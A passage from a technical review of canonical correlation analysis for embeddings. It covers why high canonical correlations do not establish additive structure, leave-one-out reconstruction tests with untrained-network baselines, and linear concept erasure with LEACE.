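Agreement between two random halves of the data is a stricter test, since the halves share no items. Comparing the weights directly can be misleading, because different sets of weights may produce nearly the same variate when columns overlap. A better comparison applies both sets of weights to the same held-out items and correlates the resulting variates. A correlation near 1 or −1 means that the component is stable, even if the weights of individual overlapping attributes are not. Leaving out one item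 at a time, as Dinga and colleagues did, changes the data so little that passing the test is almost no evidence of stability, though failing it clearly shows instability.

Separate regressions show whether an attribute that looks important in a component can be predicted from the embedding on its own. The researcher fits one regression per attribute and reports the area under the ROC curve on held-out items, which can be compared across common and rare attributes. In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues ran classifiers for gender, age and occupation alongside CCA, using balanced data, which also removes the effect of frequency. To test whether an attribute adds anything beyond those it overlaps with, the researcher can compare items that differ only in that attribute, such as sentences that mention a genre with and without a theatre name. If very few such items exist, the researcher cannot separate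 the two attributes and can justify at most a single weight for the pair.

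## Why a shared subspace does not establish shared structure

Canonical correlations can be far above chance and hold on new items, with stable weights, even when the embedding has no vectors for individual attributes. These results therefore do not show that the embedding has a vector for each attribute.

### A random vector for every combination

The 2,458 sentences that Guo and colleagues used contain 47 concepts in only 90 combinations. A model could give each combination its own random 384-dimensional vector, the same size as SBERT's, and use that vector for every sentence with the combination. The vectors of two combinations that share a concept would then be no more similar than those of two that share none. CCA between these vectors and the concept table would still give a correlation of 1 for every component.

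A smaller version with two concepts and three dimensions shows why:

| Concepts in the sentence | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| genre | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| theatre name | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| both | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Weights of 1, −1 and 0 on the three dimensions give 1 for sentences that mention a genre and 0 for the others. Weights of 3, −6 and 2 do the same for theatre names. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1. But mentioning a genre changes the vector by (2, 1, 0) if there is no theatre name and by (0, −1, −3) if there is one. These changes are almost perpendicular, so no single vector represents "genre". Dimension 2 also distinguishes sentences with exactly one of the two concepts from those with both or neither. No weighted sum of the dimensions could do this if the embedding were additive.

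In general, reproducing a column takes one weight per dimension plus a constant, and these have to satisfy one equation per combination. With $N$ combinations and $d$ dimensions, a solution exists for every possible column if

$$d \ge N - 1$$

and the vectors are in general position, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space through the others. Random vectors almost always meet this second condition. The sentence data need 89 dimensions and SBERT has 384. The film users have 14 combinations of gender and age, so 13 of their 50 dimensions would be enough. The suffix comparison avoids the exact form of the problem if its words have more than 301 different suffix combinations.

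With fewer dimensions the fit is only partial, but it can still be close. If the 90 combinations were equally common and had random 40-dimensional vectors, a single concept would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{40/89} = 0.67$ with the embedding, and the best weighted sum of 47 concepts would have a correlation of almost 1.

The usual checks do not expose the random code:

- Shuffling the sentences gives a highest correlation of only about 0.32, because the 90 vectors span just 89 dimensions. The true pairing, at 1, easily beats that.
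- The correlation is also 1 on held-out sentences, since their combinations already occur in the fitting data.
- The redundancy index would be about 47/89, or 53%, if the 47 columns were independent and the combinations equally common. With only 90 distinct vectors to fit, 47 columns explain about half the variance by chance.

Two changes to these checks do expose it. The first is to shuffle whole combinations, so that all the sentences with one combination receive the labels of another. Every shuffle then also gives a correlation of 1, so the p-value is 1. The second is to hold out entire combinations, which lowers the held-out correlation to chance. Reconstruction tests for additive structure also rely on holding out entire combinations.

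SBERT is very unlikely to work like this. Real sentences with the same concepts also have different embeddings, which pulls the correlations below 1. But a random code with added noise would still have correlations well above the shuffled level, which is all Guo and colleagues' CCA result shows for the sentences.

### Random codes in brains and networks

Neuroscientists consider random codes a plausible description of real neurons. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys performing a task with eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. If each condition produced a random pattern across enough neurons, a linear decoder could learn any of these divisions, but a decoder trained on only some of the conditions would perform at chance on the rest. In the recorded neurons,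 however, decoders for several variables worked on conditions absent from their training, and many other divisions were also decodable.

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity while two macaques learned that certain pairings of colour and shape predicted a reward. They recorded from 376 neurons in total, with a new sample in each session. Early in training, the activity resembled a random code, and a linear decoder could recover colour, shape and the rewarded pairing. As the animals learned, colour and shape became harder to decode, while the pairing remained decodable. In this case, more attributes were decodable when the activity was less organised around the task.

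Artificial networks can have the same property without any training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two random numbers through a fixed non-linear transformation and a small network. With about 100 output features, a weighted sum of the untrained network's features predicted both numbers almost perfectly, but the numbers predicted only about 20% of the features' variance in wide networks. When they trained the network to report the numbers, weighted sums of its features still predicted them perfectly, and the explained share of the features' variance rose to 78%, or to 99% with a penalty on large weights. This share is the variance-weighted redundancy index from the previous section, so the three networks had redundancies of about 0.2, 0.78 and 0.99, although all had perfect or near-perfect canonical correlations.

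The same researchers tested DINOv3, an image model, on drawn scenes with 12 known object coordinates. The model's vectors predicted the coordinates with an average $R^2$ of 0.88, but the coordinates explained only 18% of the variance in the vectors, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, the coordinates explained about a third as much variance as the best 12 directions could. The vectors of larger DINOv3 models predicted the coordinates better, but the coordinates explained less of their variance. Predicting an attribute more accurately from an embedding therefore does not necessarily mean that the attribute explains more of the embedding's variance.

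Reverse prediction has its own weaknesses. On two other sets of images, training made the known factors more readable but lowered the share of variance they explained. The untrained vectors varied in very few directions, so a few factors could easily explain most of their variance.

### The additive part is what CCA selects

The random code passes because CCA picks directions in the embedding along which the items' positions match a weighted sum of attributes. The embedding therefore looks additive along those directions by construction. Everything else, including the interactions between attributes, lies in directions that CCA leaves out.

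Uselis and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers. Suppose that every combination of concept values occurs, and that each classifier gives one fixed score for the correct value of its concept and a lower fixed score for each wrong value. Then an additive embedding exists that produces exactly the same scores, so we cannot determine from the scores alone whether the original embedding was additive.

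Spare dimensions are not necessary if the standard is correct classification. With two concepts in two dimensions, a point only has to fall in the right region of the plane, and it can move within that region without causing an error. In several constructed examples with perfect classification, sums of concept vectors accounted for 32% to 83% of the variance after whitening. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) accordingly reports two separate measures for the image models it trains, the accuracy of linear classifiers and the fit of an additive reconstruction.

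A canonical correlation of 1 is a stricter standard. If all the correlations are 1 and the embedding has exactly as many independent dimensions as the attribute table, each embedding dimension is a weighted sum of attributes, so the embedding is additive. Studies of embeddings almost never meet this condition. SBERT, for example, has 384 dimensions for 47 concepts, so at least 337 dimensions can encode something else.

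### Distances, angles, variance and axes

Any invertible linear mixing of the dimensions leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, so CCA cannot detect anything that such mixing alters. Take four items, one for each combination of two attributes $a_1$ and $a_2$, with +1 for present and −1 for absent. Each of these embeddings has canonical correlations of 1 and 1 with the attributes:

| Embedding | Nearest neighbour of the item with both attributes | Angle between the two attribute vectors | Variance due to $a_1$ |
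|---|---|---|---|
| $(3a_1,\; a_2)$ | the item with only $a_1$ | 90° | 90% |
| $(a_1,\; 3a_2)$ | the item with only $a_2$ | 90° | 10% |
| $(2a_1 - 2a_2,\; \tfrac{1}{2}a_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2)$ | the item with neither | 152° | 50% |

All three are additive, but a nearest-neighbour search would return a different item with each one. So even when an embedding is additive, CCA does not show which items are similar in the embedding.

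Raghu and colleagues wanted this invariance when they introduced CCA for networks. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) justifies it mainly on the grounds that a layer's output usually passes through a linear transformation before the network uses it again, so the next layer could undo any mixing. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that training is sensitive to such transformations, as the popularity of batch normalisation suggests. A network may be able to use a low-variance direction in principle but take much longer to learn to use it.

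In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) ran CCA between pairs of image models and trained linear classifiers on the resulting variates. They describe the shared subspace as the models' shared semantic content. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.7–44.8% with each of three larger partners. But that model has the fewest dimensions, so CCA kept all 192 of them and only whitened and rotated them. The variates contained the same information as the original vectors, and the choice of partner, which only determined the rotation, hardly mattered. The gain most likely came from whitening, which makes a linear classifier easier to train, rather than from content shared with the partner.

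When CCA discarded dimensions, accuracy was lower than when it kept them all. The next model up reached 65.9% with 192 dimensions and 68.4% with its full 384. On Caltech-101, an image collection with very unequal class sizes, accuracy was lower with the CCA projections than without them. These results are only weak evidence that the directions two models share are the ones that carry meaning.

Word embeddings can differ substantially even when their canonical correlations are high. In *On the Convergent Properties of Word Embedding Methods*, Tian, Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) trained the word-vector method GloVe twice on the same text, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of vectors was 0.74, but individual dimensions correlated at only about 0.22, even when matched as well as possible. Both runs answered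 74% of analogy questions correctly, though not always the same ones. For the word that relates to *slow* as *worst* relates to *bad*, one run gave *slowest* and the other *pace*. Some of the disagreement could come from information that the runs did not share, since the mean canonical correlation was well below 1, and some could come from differences in the distances between words.

The low match between single dimensions fits the earlier argument that the axes of word vectors are arbitrary. The axes of language models are slightly less arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each unit of one model to its most similar unit in another. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation of the axes. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 comparisons. CCA would give identical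 results before and after the rotation.

CCA also analyzes an embedding separately from the part of the model that uses it. A language model computes next-word probabilities by multiplying the embedding of the preceding text with a vector for each possible word. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can have a mean canonical correlation of 1 for both the text embeddings and the word vectors, yet score below the maximum on a measure that considers the two together. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) states more generally that the more transformations a measure ignores, the fewer differences it can detect.

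### When attributes correlate with each other

Suppose two attributes correlate at 0.6, and an embedding encodes attribute 1 perfectly but contains no information about attribute 2 beyond what attribute 1 provides. A separate CCA for each attribute then gives a canonical correlation of 1 for attribute 1 and 0.6 for attribute 2. A researcher who tested only attribute 2 would conclude that the embedding encodes it moderately well.

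CCA with both columns is more informative: it finds one component with a correlation of 1, and the second correlation is 0 apart from sampling error. If the embedding encoded both attributes separately, there would be two strong components. The attribute weights of 1 and 0 correctly indicate that the embedding encodes only attribute 1, while the loadings of 1 and 0.6 suggest that it encodes both.

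The weights are reliable here only because the labels have no errors. Suppose annotators make mistakes that are unrelated to attribute 2, and the recorded attribute 1 correlates at 0.9 with the true one. With columns scaled to variance 1, the weights are then proportional to 0.81 and 0.16. Attribute 2 gets a positive weight because it helps correct the errors in attribute 1. With thousands of items, this weight would be statistically significant, and collecting more items would not remove it.

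Sentence concepts are especially prone to this problem. If "location" can be predicted from the embeddings of sentences that name a theatre, those embeddings may encode the city or only the theatre.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found similar errors in scores for testing whether a model has recovered the true factors behind its data. They built artificial embeddings with known contents, so any misleading score had to come from the method. One common score is the average $R^2$ from predicting each factor with a linear probe. When an embedding left out some factors, the probe partly predicted them from correlated factors that remained. In the two-attribute example, the average $R^2$ would be $(1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68$, although the embedding contains only one attribute.

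Another score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each factor with one embedding dimension and averages the correlations. It is meant to be high only if each dimension represents a single factor, but it reached 0.97 for an embedding that mixed all the factors when they were strongly correlated. It also reached 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many dimensions as samples. The $R^2$ score avoided both errors because it used held-out data and did not depend on the axes. But because it does not depend on the axes, $R^2$, like CCA, cannot show whether each factor has its own dimension.

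### Causes outside the table

The attribute that an embedding encodes may not be in the table. Suppose longer sentences mention a theatre more often, and the embedding reflects sentence length but not theatres. If length correlates at 0.5 with the theatre label and at 0.9 with a direction of the embedding, the label correlates with that direction at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Word frequency can similarly produce a correlation between suffix labels and the embedding if words with certain suffixes are rarer than others.

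Partial CCA, described earlier, deals with this by removing length from both tables first. For one label $x$, one embedding direction $y$ and one nuisance variable $z$, the correlation that remains is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

which is 0 here, because 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.

The correction works only as well as the researcher can measure the nuisance variable. Suppose the embedding reflects how complicated a request is, and the number of words correlates with complexity at 0.8. If complexity replaces length in the example, the word count correlates at 0.40 with the label and at 0.72 with the embedding. Controlling for the word count still leaves a correlation of 0.25 between the label and the embedding, which is due to complexity rather than theatres. A linear correction also misses curved relations, so adding a column for each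 of several ranges of length is safer than relying on the word count alone.

One can also remove too much. The suffix -ness makes a word longer, so removing word length would also remove part of what distinguishes words ending in -ness. Part of speech can be removed to test whether suffixes matter beyond word class, or left in to test whether they have any linear relation to the embedding.

Partial CCA doesn't detect a random code. A researcher could remove the other 46 concepts from both tables and test the remaining one alone, but the correlation would again be 1. Some weighted sum of the random vectors reproduces that concept exactly, and still does after the removal.

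### Two embeddings and one attribute

If two embeddings both correlate with the same attributes, it is tempting to conclude that they represent those attributes in the same way. How far they must agree depends on the size of the correlations. Suppose a variate from each embedding has correlation $r$ with the same attribute variate. In the geometric picture, each lies at an angle of $\arccos r$ from the attribute variate, so the angle between them is at most twice as large. Their correlation is therefore at least

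$$\cos(2 \arccos r) = 2r^2 - 1$$

The table compares this minimum with the correlation to expect if the two variates have nothing in common apart from the attribute:

| Correlation of each variate with the attribute | Lowest possible correlation between them | If the attribute is all they share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
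| 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.36 |

Two variates that each have a correlation of 0.6 with an attribute $a$ can have a correlation as low as −0.28 with each other. This happens when one is $0.6a + 0.8e$ and the other is $0.6a - 0.8e$, where $e$ is uncorrelated with $a$ and both $a$ and $e$ have variance 1. The shared attribute term contributes 0.36 to their correlation, and the opposite $e$ terms contribute −0.64. When each variate's correlation with the attribute is below about 0.71, the two variates need not be positively correlated.

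The bound also requires the attribute variate to be the same for both embeddings. Separate CCA runs choose separate attribute weights, so the first component for SBERT might separate film requests from restaurant requests, while the first component for OpenAI's model separates flight requests from all others. Two correlations of 0.9 would then not show whether the embeddings agree. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the attribute weights in advance or by correlating the two embedding variates directly.

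*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* provides a real example of reversal. It found that hippocampal activity for a participant's own position and for the positions of two kinds of prey on a screen occupied subspaces that a linear transformation could map onto each other. A decoder trained to tell left from right for the participant's own position scored 0.73 when applied to the prey that the participant chose, but 0.32 when applied to the prey that the participant did not choose. A score so far below 0.5 means that left and right had swapped places along the decoder's direction. The subspaces were linearly related in both cases, but the decoder worked only for the chosen prey.

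High agreement between two embeddings does not prove that they share structure. If each of the 90 concept combinations has a single random vector in one model and an independent random vector in another, CCA between the models finds 89 correlations of exactly 1, because any function of the combination is a linear function of the vectors in both models. Yet the distances between combinations in one model are unrelated to those in the other.

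This affects how to read Wang and colleagues' comparison of 23 language models. They interpret the agreement between the models' sycophancy-related directions as a shared functional core. For a single yes/no label, the attribute variate is automatically the same in every model. If a direction in each of two models correlates at 0.9 with whether an answer is sycophantic, the two directions must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more, even if the models produce such answers in completely different ways. Wang and colleagues also altered the selected neurons to see what changed, which is better evidence about function than the correlations.

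### When readability is the right question

These objections apply to claims about structure, which some uses of CCA do not need. In a privacy audit, for example, the question is whether someone with access to the film recommender's user vectors could infer a person's gender. A random code for the 14 combinations of gender and age would reveal gender completely, even though gender would have no vector of its own. Confounding also matters less here, because vectors that encode only a taste for certain films still create a privacy risk if that taste predicts gender.

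The same reasoning partly applies to bias audits. If gender can be read linearly from the embeddings, any later system with a linear first step could learn to use it, though a particular system may not. A low correlation is weaker evidence of safety than a high one is of risk, because a non-linear method might still recover the attribute.

Readability is also the relevant property when choosing a layer. In the speech studies, canonical correlations with word labels ranked the layers in nearly the same order as task performance did. The tasks used small predictors that read from a fixed layer, so it made little difference whether the layer stored words additively or in some other readable form. Comparisons between layers of one model also use the same labels and usually the same number of dimensions, which removes several of the problems above.

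CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations helps when testing whether two embeddings are linear transformations of each other. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) uses the mean canonical correlation between two trained models for this purpose. It warns that a network's many noisy dimensions can produce spuriously high correlations, so even this use needs a permutation baseline.

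## Tests of whether attributes add up in the embedding

If an embedding has additive structure, a researcher can predict the vector of an attribute combination that wasn't in the fitting data. CCA doesn't test this, so in 2025 Guo and colleagues followed it with a second test, leave-one-out reconstruction.

### Predicting a combination left out of the fit

For sentences and film users, the procedure is:

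1. Average the embeddings of all items with the same combination of attributes, so that both A and U have one row per combination.
2. Leave out one combination and solve $AX = U$ for the others by least squares. Each row of $X$ is the vector of one attribute.
3. Add up the vectors of the attributes in the left-out combination.
4. Compare this sum with the combination's actual average embedding.
5. Repeat for every combination and average the scores.

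One score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors. Another is a retrieval score such as Hits@5, the share of combinations whose actual vector is among the five closest to the prediction.

The random code from the previous section fails this test, even though both canonical correlations were 1 in its small version. If we leave out the sentences with both concepts, least squares gives genre the vector (2, 1, 0) and theatre name the vector (1, 1, 2). Their sum, (3, 2, 2), has a cosine of only 0.17 with the actual vector, (1, 0, −1), and both single-concept vectors are closer to the sum than the actual vector is. In a larger version with 90 combinations, each with its own random vector, the other vectors contain no information about the missing one, so Hits@5 would be near the guessing rate of 5/90, or 0.056.

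Even an additive embedding can fail this test for some combinations. If a concept occurs in only one combination, leaving that combination out removes all the evidence about the concept's vector. The 47 sentence concepts occur in about six to eight combinations on average, but some may occur in far fewer.

### Results for sentences, users and words

Guo and colleagues ran the test on three sentence models, with 100 shuffled pairings for comparison:

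| Embeddings | Cosine, true | Cosine, shuffled | Share of the gap to 1 closed | Hits@5, true | Hits@5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 56% | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 56% | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 65% | 0.52 | 0.05 |

A random code could not produce these results, so they are much stronger evidence of additive structure than the canonical correlations are. The structure is incomplete, however, since about four in ten combinations are not among the five closest vectors.

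The raw cosines are misleading. Llama's is the highest, but so is its shuffled cosine, because its sentence vectors have a large part in common. If this part makes up two thirds of each vector's squared length, a prediction of that part alone has a cosine of 0.82. The fourth column allows for this by dividing the improvement over shuffling by the largest possible improvement. Subtracting the overall mean from all embeddings before the fit would be a more direct fix.

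For the film users, the 2025 study reports a cosine of 0.97 and a Hits@1 of 0.94 across the 14 combinations of gender and age. (Thirteen correct out of 14 would be 0.93, so 0.94 may be an average over several runs.) In *Compositional Fusion*, which used the multiplicative scoring rule, Guo and colleagues had found a higher cosine, 0.998, but a lower Hits@1, 0.79. The cosines for shuffled data in that paper were already between 0.965 and 0.990.

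Word2vec gave the worst results. Its test used 278 words, most with three suffixes, and 45 columns for roots and suffixes. The cosine was 0.44, which is low but higher than in any shuffled pairing. In the 2023 version, the correct word was among the ten closest 33% of the time, compared with at most 8% after shuffling. The attribute table may partly explain the weak results. Seventeen of the columns appear to be suffixes, which leaves 28 for roots, but the published word list contains more than 28 roots. Many words would then have no column for their root, and suffixes alone do not distinguish *tyrannically* from *satanically*.

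The best result comes from sentences that the researchers built for the purpose. In 2023, they combined 10 subjects, 10 verbs and 10 objects into 1,000 sentences such as "The cat sat on the mat". Sums of three word vectors had a cosine of 0.984 with the SBERT embeddings of left-out sentences, and retrieved the right sentence out of 1,000 in 99.5% of cases. Shuffled pairings never exceeded 0.4%. (The paper's discussion gives 77% and 64% instead, without explaining the difference.)

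These sentences are unusually favourable to an additive model. They all have the same template and number of tokens, and each word occurs in 100 of them, so its vector is easy to estimate. SBERT also normally produces a sentence vector by averaging token vectors, and this average would be perfectly additive if the tokens did not influence each other.

### What averaging hides

The film result describes the average vectors of 14 groups, which divide 6,040 users into about 431 per group. Suppose gender and age explain 2% of the variance in individual users' vectors. Averaging over 431 users keeps that 2% and divides the remaining 98% by 431, which leaves 0.23%. Gender and age would then explain about 90% of the variance between the group averages. So gender and age can predict the group averages almost perfectly even if they explain very little of the variation between individual users.

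In 2023, the researchers also ran the test with occupation, which split the users into 241 groups of about 25. Hits@1 fell from 0.79 to 0.23. Finding the right group is harder among 241 than among 14, but the reconstruction error also moved closer to the best shuffled result, from 58% below it with 14 groups to only 5% below it with 241. Smaller groups keep more individual variation, and occupation may also add less than gender and age do.

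The sentence scores have the same limitation, since they average about 27 sentences per combination. The Hits@5 of 0.59 measures how well sums of concept vectors recover the average request of a given kind, and the fit for a single request is probably much worse. A study could report both fits by also predicting individual items from the fitted attribute vectors and giving the share of the items' variance that the vectors explain.

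### An untrained network also does well

Guo and colleagues repeated the sentence test on versions of BERT saved at different points in training. The sentence vector was BERT's output for the marker that opens every input.

| Training steps | Cosine, true | Cosine, shuffled | Share of the gap to 1 closed | Hits@5, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 2% | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.8787 | 0.7722 | 47% | 0.55 |
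| 40,000 | 0.8773 | 0.7724 | 46% | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.9201 | 0.8323 | 52% | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9545 | 0.9149 | 47% | 0.44 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.9538 | 0.9094 | 49% | 0.48 |

Shuffled Hits@5 was about 0.04 at every stage. The researchers conclude that untrained embeddings do not capture relationships between concepts and that additive structure emerges through training. The cosines support this, although nearly all of the change happens in the first 20,000 steps.

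The retrieval results do not support this claim. The untrained network, whose weights are random, found about 40 of the 90 combinations, and BERT found about 43 after two million training steps. Guo and colleagues say the untrained model's high cosine similarity results from initialisation, but they do not discuss its retrieval score.

The input words are a likely explanation. An untrained BERT still assigns each word its own random vector, and its layers mix these vectors in roughly the same way for every sentence. The output for the opening marker is therefore a large part shared by all sentences plus a small, roughly additive contribution from the words. Requests that mention a genre contain words such as *adventure* and *comedy*, and requests that mention a location contain city names. Averaged over many sentences, the genre words contribute one fairly constant vector and the location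 words another. Sums of concept vectors can therefore predict a new combination, even though the network has learned nothing about either concept.

The common part would also explain why the cosine is close to 1 with or without shuffling. Retrieval depends only on how the candidates differ, so small differences can be enough. It is still surprising that retrieval works so well when the true pairing closes only 2% of the gap, and this explanation needs a direct test.

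The layer results for SBERT offer some support. Hits@5 was 0.59 at layer 0, rose to 0.66 at layer 4 and returned to 0.59 at the final layer. This version of SBERT has six transformer layers and the researchers list seven sets of results, so layer 0 is almost certainly the average of the word vectors before the first transformer layer. By this measure, the final sentence embedding is no more additive than that average.

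Shuffling cannot reveal any of this. It breaks the link between concepts and words along with any link that training created, so it only tests whether labels and embeddings are related at all. Two further baselines would help:

- **An untrained copy of the network**, with the same architecture, inputs and labels. Any advantage of the trained network is due to training. Several random initialisations are better than one, since each gives a different score.
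- **Word counts or averaged word vectors** in place of the embeddings. Any advantage over these is due to how the network combines words.

Research on linear probes uses a similar safeguard. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising which words have which label. Control tasks check for this by giving each word a random label and testing whether the probe learns those labels too. In the speech models described earlier, comparisons with untrained copies showed that the pattern across transformer layers came from training.

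### When additive structure predicts something more

Uselis and colleagues provide the best evidence that additive structure predicts how a model handles new combinations of attributes. Their theorem, introduced earlier, concerns classifiers that must work on every combination of two-valued concepts after training on only some of them. Trained for long enough, such a classifier converges to the boundary with the widest possible margin between the two classes. If retraining on other combinations must never change its probabilities, every combination has to lie exactly at the edge of that margin. Changing one concept then moves the vector by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the other concepts are. The shifts for different concepts must also be perpendicular. Conversely, perpendicular, additive shifts are sufficient for this kind of generalisation.

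Using real image models, the researchers trained classifiers on 10% of the concept combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Across three datasets, models with more additive embeddings were also more accurate. Sums of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. An untrained network scored lowest on both additivity and accuracy. The average cosine between the shifts for different concepts was about 0.1 in trained models and 0.32 in the untrained one.

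This comparison includes an untrained network, unlike the results for SBERT, OpenAI's model and Llama 2, and it links additivity to performance on new combinations. But a better model could be more additive and more accurate for separate reasons. The researchers also measured additivity only within the directions the classifiers used, after whitening, so, as with CCA, most of the embedding could be non-additive without affecting the score.

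A theory of why language models might be additive comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, a method unrelated to CCA despite its name. They treat text as the product of hidden concepts such as tense or topic. They prove that a model trained to predict the next word will represent a text $x$ approximately as

$$f(x) \approx M\,\ell(x) + b$$

where $\ell(x)$ lists the logarithm of the probability of each concept value given the text, $M$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. Each concept value therefore contributes its own vector, multiplied by its log-probability. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model predicts optimally and that the text leaves almost no doubt about its concepts.

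If the theory is right, a yes/no attribute table can only approximate the true structure. For example, when a request names a well-known theatre, the embedding would reflect the probability of its city, but the table contains a 0 for location. Part of the error in a reconstruction test would then come from the labels rather than from interactions between concepts.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a structure based on sets of attributes instead of sums. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and an item has the attribute if it lies beyond the threshold in that direction. A concept such as "bird" is the region where several attributes hold at once. These concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most general common subconcept and a most specific common superconcept.

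Any yes/no table, even a random one, produces a lattice, so evidence about language models has to come from how well the directions recover known facts. Xiong found these directions with a regularised form of linear discriminant analysis, which is closely related to CCA with a single attribute column. For animals, plants and other WordNet categories, the directions recovered attributes with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of up to 83.2%. Scores computed from the directions also identified which concepts were subconcepts of others, with an F1 of up to 77.1%. In that best case, a simpler method based on averages reached 66.7% and random directions 47.3%.

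The second result may go only slightly beyond reading one attribute at a time. If the attributes of "eagle" and "bird" are both readable, comparing the two lists is often enough to tell that an eagle is a kind of bird. The operation for common subconcepts also gave doubtful results. For *horse* and *zebra*, it returned *horse*, *pony* and *stallion*, none of which is a kind of zebra. The study has no untrained-network baseline, so some of the attribute information could come from the words in the concept names.

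### Erasing an attribute to see whether the model uses it

Neither reconstruction nor a lattice shows that a model uses an attribute. The most direct CCA-related test is to erase the attribute from the embedding and measure the effect on the model's output. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method for this, least-squares concept erasure, which starts from the same quantities as CCA.

The whitened cross-covariance $K$ from the CCA calculation has right singular vectors $h_k$, one for each component. Let $H$ contain those whose canonical correlation is above zero. For an embedding $u$, written as a row, and the average embedding $\bar u$, LEACE computes

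$$u' = u - (u - \bar u)\, C_{UU}^{-1/2} H H^\top C_{UU}^{1/2}$$

The method whitens the embedding, projects it onto the canonical directions, converts the projection back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the embedding. Afterwards, all canonical correlations with the attribute are zero on the fitting data. For one-hot labels, this means every category has the same average embedding. The paper proves that no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess, and that no other linear edit achieves this with a smaller average squared change.

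In the earlier eight-item example, erasing $a_2$ sets $u_2$ to zero for every item, which also removes the fifth of $u_2$'s variance that came from the interaction between the two attributes. LEACE removes weakly correlated directions as completely as strongly correlated ones. In a worked example by Tello Ayala and colleagues, every direction of a small embedding had some covariance with the features to be erased, so LEACE reduced the whole embedding to zero, even though some of the covariances were small.

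Almost any damage to a network makes it worse, so a test of whether the network uses a property needs a control. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared erasing grammatical properties from BERT with deleting the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any change.

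| Property erased | Directions | Accuracy after LEACE | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Deleting random directions did almost no harm, so the losses come from something specific to the erased directions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, failed this control for the first two properties. It needed more than 700 projections, and the same number of random projections did more damage than the method's own.

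The researchers also gave the model the correct labels after erasure, and accuracy rose to about 97%. They take this as evidence that the missing property caused the drop in accuracy. However, 97% is higher than the original accuracy, so the labels supplied information that BERT did not have before, which weakens this evidence.

An attribute can be easiest to read from one layer but do the most damage when erased from another. *LEACE* found that erasing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage in layer 11, although linear classifiers read it best from earlier layers. Erasing it from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletion left the loss at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the apparent importance of an attribute depends partly on the method.

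### What erasure leaves behind and what else it removes

Erasure removes only linear information, and removal is guaranteed only on the data used to fit it. A later non-linear layer may still recover the attribute, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the model ignores it. In one *LEACE* experiment, the researchers erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies and used the erased embeddings to predict professions. The gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings.

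Edits that shrink the directions associated with a concept, without deleting them, may remove no information about it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested such a filter. New linear classifiers were as accurate after the filter as before, at 89.3%, because they could compensate with larger weights. The filter is an invertible linear change, so it would also leave the canonical correlations unchanged. Such an edit may still change a model's output, since the later layers keep their old weights.

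Correlated attributes cause a different problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied embeddings of medical images that hospitals might share for a permitted task. Suppose the task label $W$ and a private attribute $Z$ are both yes/no, and $W = 1$ is more common by $\beta$ among items with $Z = 1$ than among the rest. If the embedding reveals nothing linear about $Z$ beyond what $W$ does, its average depends only on $W$. With $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the averages at $W = 1$ and $W = 0$, the averages for the two values of $Z$ differ by

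$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

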